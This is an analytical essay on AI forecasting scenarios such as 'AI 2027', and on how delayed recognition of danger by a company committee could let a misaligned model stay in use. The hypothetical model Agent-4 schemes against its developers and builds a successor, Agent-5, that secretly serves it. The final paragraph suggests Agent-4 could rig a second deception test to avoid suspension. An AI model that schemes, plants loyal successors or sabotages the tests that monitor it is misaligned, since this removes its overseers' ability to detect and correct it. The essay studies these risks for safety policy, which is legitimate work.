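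Precaution was easy to justify because the measures were fairly light and reversible. The same rule would be harder to apply to a research speed-up if the required response were a pause. Still, if Anthropic's 2026 threshold had applied unless the company could show that AI's effect was well below a doubling, it would have been clear in August whether the threshold applied.

The company also wrote these rules and decides whether it has met them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an EA Forum post from the time of the release, complained that such policies were voluntary and that the United States had no binding regulation of the most advanced models. A company can loosen a threshold as a model approaches it, when keeping the threshold would start to cost the company money.

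*AI 2040: Plan A*, a follow-up to *AI 2027*, proposes that governments agree on limits in advance. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the files that contain the trained model, so that outside groups can check their work. Under such a deal, nobody has to identify the decisive month, because the limits are already in force when it comes. The governments would have to recognise only that a decisive moment might come, which is easier than recognising it when it does, but the two rivals would have to sign before the danger is obvious.

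### The October vote, six weeks late

Scenario writers can account for mistaken recognition by recording what each group believes separately from what is true. This makes a story longer and harder to follow, and it creates many more possible branches because each group can be wrong in several ways. It also shows choices that a single narrator hides.

The committee's vote on Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a good place to add a mistaken judgment to a scenario. In the original, the committee votes in October 2027, soon after the safety team's warning in September. Suppose instead that the committee first treats the warning as a false alarm and takes it seriously six weeks later. OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 in the meantime, as it does in the race ending.

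| Date | What is true | What the safety team believes | What the decision-makers believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to build a successor that serves it | Agent-4 may be working against them | The evidence is interesting but circumstantial |
| Mid-October, the original vote | OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week | The same, still without proof | It is probably a false alarm |
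| Late November, the delayed vote | Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4, is in use | Agent-4 was probably dangerous, and Agent-5 may be too | The warning about Agent-4 was serious |

OpenBrain gets through about six years of algorithmic research during the delay. Agent-5 is already in use when the committee votes on the evidence against Agent-4. The most suspicious test results concern the older model, and going back to Agent-3, as the safety team first proposed, would now mean giving up far more progress. The vote comes only days before December, which the narrator calls the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control.

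The two committee members whose votes separate the endings in AI 2027 matter much less in this version. OpenBrain follows the race ending for six weeks without anyone having voted for it. The people with the most influence are those who could have shortened the delay, such as the whistleblower or an official who read the memo in September and put it aside. The committee might still vote 6–4 to slow down, but too late to lead to the hopeful ending. In this respect, AI 2027 overstates how much the outcome depends on deliberate choice, although it does say that people might never have caught Agent-4.

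The delay would be more harmful in a closer race. OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival in *AI 2027*, but in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American competitors are only one month behind it. A six-week delay is longer than that lead, so competitors could have equally capable systems by the time OpenBrain's leaders recognised the danger. Shutting down Agent-4 would not remove the risk from those systems.

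Now suppose that OpenBrain had set a threshold in April 2027, under which it would suspend any model for two weeks if two independent tests suggested that the model was deceiving its developers. Both the noise test and the tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity would have raised the alarm in September, and OpenBrain would have suspended the model without a vote. Each suspension would use up about a quarter of the two-month lead, so the company could afford roughly four. If a quarter of alarms are right, as in the example above, and each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of the four is real is:

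1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 68%

The company would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of giving up its entire lead for nothing. Two weeks might also be too short to prove the suspicion, in which case the committee would face the same vote with a smaller lead. And Agent-4, which handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, might learn about the rule and make sure the second test never raised an alarm.
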